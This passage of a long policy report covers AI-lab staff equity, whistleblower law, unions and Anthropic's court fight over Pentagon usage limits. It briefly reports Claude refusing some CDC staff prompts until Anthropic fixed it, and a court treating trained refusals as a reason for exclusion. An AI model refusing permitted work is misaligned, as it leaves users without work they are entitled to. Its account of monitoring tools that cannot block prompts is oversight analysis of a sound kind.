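Shares give staff another reason to hesitate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports 1.77 billion shares under stock options, which let employees buy at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. These 2.80 billion shares were worth $232.5 billion at the offer price of $83, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Employees must pay an average of $2.91 a share to use their options, which reduces the total by only about $5 billion.

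The average is much higher than what a typical employee has because early employees hold so much of the total. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each. If so, the other 2,500 hold at most $25 billion, and the richer half of the workforce has at least 89% of the total. The median employee probably has a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The total may also include awards to former employees, who are not among the 5,300.

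Most of this wealth is still at risk. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes billions of insiders' shares that their owners cannot sell yet. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, so someone who had $10 million at the offer price and sold a tenth would have lost about $960,000 overnight on the rest. A public warning about a dangerous model could easily lower the share price as much, reducing the wealth of the person who gave it and of every colleague who holds shares.

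Wealth can also make people braver. The same employee has $1 million in cash before tax and could manage without a salary for years. Pressure to stay quiet is probably greatest for people with unvested awards, which they have not yet worked long enough to own and would normally lose by leaving. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

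### What the law protects

Three sets of rules deal with people who report dangers from AI, although one of them is still only a bill.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Most other staff, contractors, and disclosures to the press |
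| The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security; breaches of federal law on AI; security flaws that could let someone steal the technology | It has no force unless Congress passes it |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, suppliers' workers and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | Dangers that break no EU law; military and national-security uses |

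SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists can report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

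Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and managers want to release it anyway. SB 53 protects a member of the testing team who tells the attorney general, but not a sales engineer who saw the same results. An older California law, however, covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. Neither law protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act on a report.

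The federal bill would fill the largest gaps in SB 53. It would cover every employee and contractor in the country, let them take a complaint to the Department of Labor and then to court, and stop employers from making workers sign away these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties.

Anthropic's listing gave its staff another protection, because federal law shields employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. An employee who believed that the company had lied about safety in its prospectus could tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. British law protects certain public-interest disclosures by DeepMind's London staff, even after they leave, and overrides contracts that forbid those disclosures. It does not protect criticism in general.

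None of these laws would have done much to protect the people who protested against Maven or the Pentagon contracts. They objected to work that was legal, and whistleblower law mainly protects people who expose lawbreaking or serious hidden danger.

### A union at Google DeepMind

Staff who object to lawful work need a different kind of power, and some at DeepMind hope to get it from a union. In spring 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition jointly with another union, Unite. Google replied that there had been no vote of the whole staff. The union members wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

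Google declined to recognise the unions in May but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The unions thought managers never took the talks seriously, while Google says it acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of staff covered at about 1,000, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. Writing on 1 December, Steinhorn expected a vote soon.

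Winning the ballot would not settle the argument over military work. Google says the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. It has a good case, because British law requires an employer that loses such a ballot to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and other subjects are negotiated only if both sides agree. The union could still organise people whose departure would hurt Google, and a right to refuse a project is a smaller request than cancelling the contract. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff influence had always depended on making controversial projects too damaging to continue.

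Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new British law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn.

### Contractors and data workers

Frontier models also depend on people who rate answers, label data and read disturbing text so that a model can learn to avoid it. Most work for outside firms and hold no shares in the developer. These firms can usually replace them much faster than a developer can replace a research engineer.

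TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI for about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. In September 2025 WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google said they were employed by GlobalLogic, another outsourcing company, or its subcontractors, not by Google. According to WIRED, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the contractors' work to train a system that could replace them.

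These workers may see problems that engineers miss, since they read thousands of a model's answers. SB 53 does not protect them if they report those problems. The EU directive covers contractors and suppliers' workers, but someone in Nairobi would struggle to use it to win back a job. American employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. It admits contractors and has negotiated agreements for some of them, although Alphabet does not recognise it for collective bargaining.

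## Whether a supplier can limit how a government uses its AI

Google's staff could not stop the company from signing with the Pentagon. A company that shares their objections has more power, because it can write limits on use into the contract. Anthropic did so, and the US government responded with penalties that two courts have judged very differently.

### Why a seller's terms can bind a government

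Federal procurement rules require US agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the seller offers to everyone else, as long as it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The Pentagon has a similar rule. The government gets products that companies already developed for the public, and in exchange it accepts most of the seller's ordinary terms.

Some terms fail the legal test. For example, an official cannot promise to cover a seller's future legal costs without limit, because only Congress can commit public money. A ban on a particular use doesn't raise that problem, but the agency can still decide that the ban doesn't suit its needs. It must then negotiate different terms or buy from someone else.

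If a government agency ignores a limit it has agreed to, a court can order it to pay damages. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that the Navy had infringed a German company's copyright by copying its 3D graphics program onto more than 400,000 computers without the tracking tool that was supposed to control how many people used it at once. The company eventually won $154,400.

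In a case like that, the court can award money but cannot order the government to stop. Money is a reasonably good remedy for unpaid software fees, but it would do little for people whom an agency had spied on with an AI model in breach of contract, because the contract gives rights to the supplier, not to them. The supplier would also have to discover the breach. Its main power is to stop supplying the government or to withhold the next model.

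### The "any lawful use" clause

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 requires "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. That leaves the law and the department's own rules as the only limits on use. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

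The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause in March 2026. It would license agencies to use a model for any lawful government purpose and require that the model not refuse work because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Developers train their models to decline some requests, so to comply, a supplier might have to build a different model as well as change its contract terms.

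GSA agreed in August 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches of government. It suspended Anthropic's models after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using them, then announced on 3 April that it was restoring them, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again while the Pentagon was still removing it.

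### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

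That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a human. Michael later said that Anthropic had wanted officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in approving operations.

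Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

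Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both supply the military, from renting Anthropic the computers it depends on.

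The formal designations, dated 3 March, were narrower. Hegseth used two procurement-security laws, sections 3252 and 4713, which let him keep a supplier out of certain military systems and contracts. According to Wiley, government lawyers later accepted that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

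Anthropic sued in two places because Congress sends disputes under Section 4713 straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

### Two rulings on the same refusal

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation | Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under Section 4713 |
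| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Claude posed a special risk | No more than any other opaque AI model | Yes, because its built-in restrictions might stop it from doing what the Pentagon needed |
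| Whether Anthropic had fair notice | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, the Pentagon told it promptly and then let it respond |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, with one judge dissenting |

For its free-speech claim in Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties anyway.

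Lin found the motive in the government's own statements. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Yet the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concern.

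The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth had threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the contract term, which supports the government's claim. But Lin pointed out that the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks by then. She also cited an admission by the government's lawyers that the Pentagon feared tampering with the model whatever the contract allowed. If signing would not have removed the risk of tampering, Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot fully explain the penalty.

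The refusal explains why the Pentagon would want a different supplier, but not why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised that last step. Lin's finding that these broader measures were retaliation is hard to fault. It is harder to judge whether the two designations were also retaliation. Hegseth made both on the same day over the same dispute, so the two courts cannot both be right about his motive.

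Lin also found that he had skipped required steps. He had to explain why milder measures would not work, but there was no evidence that he had considered any, even though Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Regulations also required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

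### Can Anthropic change a model the Pentagon is using?

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But according to the undisputed evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version is a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone can use it.

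The government's lawyers then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. They told Lin in July that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin answered that this was equally true of other companies' models and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

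The D.C. Circuit gave the same worry more weight. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants". Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as intended.

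Lin had looked at what seem to be some of the same events and thought them minor. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned another supplier about Claude's use in the military operation, but nobody tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

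Katsas has a good point that a supplier's good intentions don't help a soldier whose software refuses an order. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully inspect any of those models. If those two facts are enough to make a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon could exclude any of its AI suppliers whenever it liked. The majority was willing to leave that judgment to the defence secretary.

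### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

The majority relied partly on dictionary definitions. It read "manipulate" as skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as decline to grant, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) compares this with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. She read the same list of words, which begins with "sabotage", alongside the law's history and concluded that Congress meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would be "not only a risk but a certainty".

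The difference in wording between the two laws gives the majority some support. The 2010 law that Lin applied refers to an "adversary", while in 2018 Congress wrote "any person", which makes the newer law easier to apply to a friendly American company. But that wording does not show that the company manipulates a product by openly selling it with limits that the buyer has read and agreed to. Henderson's reading is more natural on that point.

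CCIA, a technology trade association, has a stake in this because its members would prefer to set their own terms, and it joined three other industry groups in a brief for Anthropic. But it is reasonable for CCIA to worry that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a bargaining tool, since Hegseth had used the designation as a threat during a negotiation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed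 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Lin has struck down the other designation, but the Pentagon can still use Section 4713 to keep Claude out of its contracts until the court changes the result.

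### What OpenAI, Google and xAI signed

Other developers accepted the Pentagon's clause, but OpenAI and Google also announced or negotiated limits that sound like Anthropic's. OpenAI published parts of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Reuters described Google's agreement in April, relying on a report by The Information. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified systems.

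| Supplier | What the Pentagon may do | Stated limits | What the supplier can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before the ban | Most military and intelligence work | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | It cannot see the military's prompts |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | It runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff |
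| Google | Any lawful government purpose | The model "should not" be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | It has no veto, and staff say it cannot see use on isolated networks |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | Nothing reported |

OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon dropped a requirement from its policy and no law replaced it, the contract's limit would shrink. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same unless Anthropic agreed to change it.

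OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. Critics attacked the first version of its agreement, which mostly listed existing laws, and within days the company announced an amendment. The new wording rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. As written, it bars a defence agency that has bought a city's phone records from using a model to identify the phones' owners. The Pentagon could still argue that a project was not "intentional" surveillance, for instance if it targeted a foreigner and also collected Americans' records in the process.

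Google's wording is weaker. It uses "should not", which expresses an expectation, while contract lawyers normally write "shall not" for a duty. The phrase about appropriate human oversight may apply to the limit on surveillance as well as the one on weapons, in which case mass surveillance with a human supervisor would be acceptable. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

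OpenAI relies on technical control to make up for the flexible wording. It keeps its model in the cloud, where it can run its own filters, instead of giving the Pentagon a copy to use alone. If this works as described, OpenAI has more power to block a military user than Anthropic ever had. This is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, in which a supplier's power to make a model refuse was a main reason to exclude that supplier. The Pentagon trusts OpenAI with this power because OpenAI accepted the clause, which suggests that the disagreement with Anthropic was largely about who has the final say.

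Outsiders cannot verify most of this. OpenAI has published only extracts of its contract, and Google's terms are public only through press reports. Neither company's customers, shareholders or staff could tell from these fragments whether the Pentagon had exceeded the agreed limits. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could, if it had the full contract and records of how the military used the model.

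### What Anthropic could see of the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Claude was still on military systems because of the six-month phase-out. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, the targeting system that Palantir now supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time.

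One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web reported. His answer is consistent with the evidence in Lin's order that Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts. The version of Claude made for national-security customers gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring tool cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no means of checking whether the military kept its promise to avoid the banned uses.

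Even with better monitoring, the strike would not have been a breach of contract. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions forbids using Claude to help people choose targets. If a person approved the attack on the school, as Amodei's description implies, the weapons were not fully autonomous, and Anthropic had allowed that kind of work. A supplier that wanted to reduce such errors would need different terms, such as minimum standards for checking how recent the intelligence is, or a right to see the results of an investigation. Michael would object to minimum standards as interference in operations. A right to see the results would be easier to defend because it would apply only after an attack.

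Giving Anthropic access to the records would also help the military. If Claude had misread old data, Anthropic's engineers would be well placed to find out why and correct the next version. At present, Anthropic may know less about Claude's part in the strike than the investigators do, even though it knows more about the model.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Before Lin's temporary order of 26 March, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars.

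The Pentagon agreement was worth at most an average of $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter. The larger danger was that other companies would drop Claude to protect their own government contracts. That mostly did not happen, and Anthropic's revenue grew quickly. The government argued that this growth showed it had done little harm. Lin gave that argument little weight because her order had blocked the broadest measures since March, so nobody knows how customers would have behaved under a lasting boycott.

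In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed Anthropic's likely loss, which it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war. Other suppliers were affected too. The industry groups told Lin that some of their members' contracts had ended and partnerships had been frozen, and that some members had to work out whether their products contained anything Claude had helped write.

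Anthropic's investors responded in different ways. Reuters reported in March that several were pressing for calm and that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Microsoft, an Anthropic investor and a large military supplier, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Lin's court. These investors wanted the penalties to end, but they did not necessarily want Anthropic to hold out over its two restrictions, since a quick compromise would also have protected their money.

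The Freedom Economy Business Association and several "values-led" investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Candide Group and Mission Driven Finance, supported Anthropic more openly in the D.C. Circuit. The American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, later joined them. The court's docket does not show that any of them owned Anthropic shares. Their brief is evidence that some investors care about how governments treat suppliers with principles, but it is weak evidence of what people with money in Anthropic thought.

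The stock market gives a better indication of whether a supplier can limit how a government uses its AI. Anthropic listed eight weeks after it lost in the D.C. Circuit and warned of political retaliation in its prospectus, but investors still bought a record amount of stock. They may have admired the refusal, or simply decided that a business growing twelvefold in a year could manage without the Pentagon.

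### The government's other levers

The government can do more to an AI developer than stop buying from it. On 12 June 2026, while both cases were in court, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. The company restored them on 1 July.

Export controls let the department require a licence before sensitive technology reaches foreigners. Under American rules, giving technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that sells one model worldwide and employs researchers from many countries would struggle to obey such an order without withdrawing the model from everyone.

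The officials cited a suspected hole in Fable 5's safeguards, a reason many safety advocates would accept. No public evidence shows that the officials were punishing Anthropic for its stance on military use. OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. That makes retaliation a less likely explanation, although the government gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

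A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argues that the government now licenses new models in practice. An executive order that month had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Without published criteria, developers and judges cannot easily tell whether officials are holding back a model for safety or for another reason.

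Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If the two models had earned only a tenth of that, and none of their users had switched to its other models, the 19 days would have cost it about $240 million in revenue, more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid in two years.

Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted to work with Anthropic, which Hegseth had called a danger. Amodei met senior White House officials in April to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually capable in cybersecurity. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it around the same time. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests why Anthropic could risk refusing, since a supplier whose product was easy to replace would have had less reason to expect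 the government to return.

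## What defence contractors show

Arms makers seldom argue with governments over how their products are used, as Anthropic has. Lockheed Martin sells F-35 fighters to the US government and lets it decide where they fly. The company's investors collect dividends, and officials control its exports, its handling of classified information and much of its accounting. Governments developed these controls over decades and could try applying them to AI developers, which now sell to the same defence ministries.

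### Contracts and audits

Sometimes only one company can build the submarine a navy needs, so competition cannot keep the price down. US law therefore requires a supplier that negotiates a large contract without competition to disclose its costs and certify that the figures are accurate. Pentagon auditors check the figures, and the government can recover what it overpaid. In 2024 Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air-defence system, agreed to pay $428 million to settle claims that it had misstated its costs.

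These rules would cover little of an AI developer's work because they exempt commercial products. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of contract that is exempt from most procurement regulations. The Pentagon can also relax many rules without asking Congress. Its AI strategy created a team that can waive any requirement not set by statute, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

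Another ordinary contract term could weaken usage restrictions. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that federal suppliers must usually keep working during a dispute with the government, which commercial contracts seldom require. A developer that thought an agency was breaking its usage restrictions might have to keep the model running until a court decided. Officials also rate contractors' performance at least once a year, so a supplier that stopped work would hurt its chances of winning later contracts. Trope suggests that both rules may have influenced Google's decision to keep working on Project Maven when its staff objected.

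The Pentagon also wants the right to modify and upgrade AI systems, in some cases without the developer's help. This demand comes from its experience with aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22, which it struggled to maintain as it wished because the makers had kept the technical data. With these rights, the military could retrain a model to remove limits the developer had built in. The National Law Review warns that the standard contract clauses were not designed for AI, and raises the question of who owns a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after extra training for a military customer.

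### Paying insiders to report fraud

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, makes anyone who knowingly cheats the federal government pay three times its loss, plus penalties. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf. They file in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, they can usually continue alone. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

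Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and $5.3 billion of the total came from cases that whistleblowers had started. But health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion, which left about $1.1 billion for everything else, including weapons and customs duties.

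The total also includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen that is under appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Without it, the total would be about $5.2 billion, still above the previous year's $3.1 billion but below the earlier record of $6.2 billion, set in 2014. Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* gives both of those earlier figures.

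The False Claims Act could apply to AI developers. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) gives the example of a military supplier that certifies its cybersecurity and then lets doctored data into its model. It also warns that fraud is hard to distinguish from honest error when a system's output depends partly on what government staff type into it.

Suppose a developer falsely certifies that a model passed a security test and collects $100 million from the government. If a court treated the whole payment as the government's loss, the developer would owe $300 million under the False Claims Act, and the engineer who exposed the fraud could receive $45 million to $90 million. For many of Anthropic's employees, that reward would exceed what they could lose from a fall in the share price. The Act also protects staff in any job from retaliation, including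 the sales engineer whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

But the Act covers only false claims for government money. A developer that breaks its published safety framework has not defrauded the Pentagon unless it promised the Pentagon to follow the framework. Even then, under a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, the falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay. Officials who had asked for fewer safeguards could hardly argue that they would have withheld payment because some were missing. The Justice Department can also ask a judge to dismiss a whistleblower's case, so the Act offers little protection against misconduct that the government wants.

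### Putting government orders first

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before any others. An AI developer whose data centres were full would then have to process the military's requests first while civilian customers waited. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this power as well established, and the Pentagon already uses it to buy software.

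The Act also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and lets him allocate their goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far it goes. When Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, he could have been making either of two demands.

He might have wanted the same model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The government could argue that removing them would change only the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it sells no unrestricted version, so the order would be for a new product. Regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on conditions gives the government a slight advantage.

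An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Companies can normally refuse orders for things they don't supply, and courts are reluctant to read sweeping powers into vague laws. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order Apple to do so, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about how its model behaves.

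The government could not requisition the model under the Act, because that power expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. But disobeying an order is a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. A threat alone might make a cautious board give in before a judge ruled.

Congress may narrow these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would limit compulsory orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority, which would weaken the limit. Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another in its draft of a stopgap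 spending bill. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the spending bill became law in September and funds the government until 11 December.

Presidents have also stretched the meaning of national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration gave $42 million to a gas pipeline supported by a Republican congressman in a close race. An AI developer could expect officials to define its duties to national defence just as loosely.

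The Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements under which competitors can cooperate with some protection from antitrust law. In *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, Roque (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who hopes that arms suppliers will use these agreements to solve supply problems together, or "essentially collude". In principle, the same protection could help AI companies that want to be careful but would slow down only if their rivals did. However, the government would have to sponsor the agreement and find that it served national defence.

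### Directors whom the government approves

Foreign investors own several companies that handle American military secrets. Britain's BAE Systems, for example, has a large US subsidiary that works on classified programmes under a special security agreement. The agreement, which is a condition of that work, puts American citizens with security clearances on its board as outside directors. These directors must outnumber the owner's representatives and have no earlier ties to the company.

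Under a stricter version, the proxy agreement, approved Americans cast the foreign owner's votes. The owner still receives the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the business. Companies have accepted these terms for decades, which suggests that investors will give up a lot of control for access to a valuable market. Amazon and Google made a similar choice when they accepted Anthropic shares without general voting rights.

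| | Outside director under a special security agreement | Director chosen by Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides on the appointment | The owner proposes a candidate and the Pentagon's security agency must approve | The trustees |
| Special responsibility | Protecting secrets and controlled technology | Balancing profit with Anthropic's public purpose, as all its directors must |
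| Duty to report breaches to the government | Yes | None that comes with the appointment |
| Main penalty if the company breaks the arrangement | Loss of its security clearance, and with it classified work | The trustees can replace their directors |

If managers ignore the outside directors, those directors can go to an agency that can cut off part of the company's revenue. The trust's directors have no such option. But the outside directors' special duty covers a much narrower subject than Anthropic's mission. A leaked blueprint is plainly a breach, whereas reasonable directors could disagree about whether three more months of testing would benefit humanity.

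Governments could adapt the idea by requiring AI developers to appoint a director who reports failed safety tests to an official body. That body should not be the Pentagon, because it would then help choose the people who supervise its own supplier. Even a civilian agency would be little use against mass surveillance if the rest of the government wanted such surveillance.

### Special shares and state stakes

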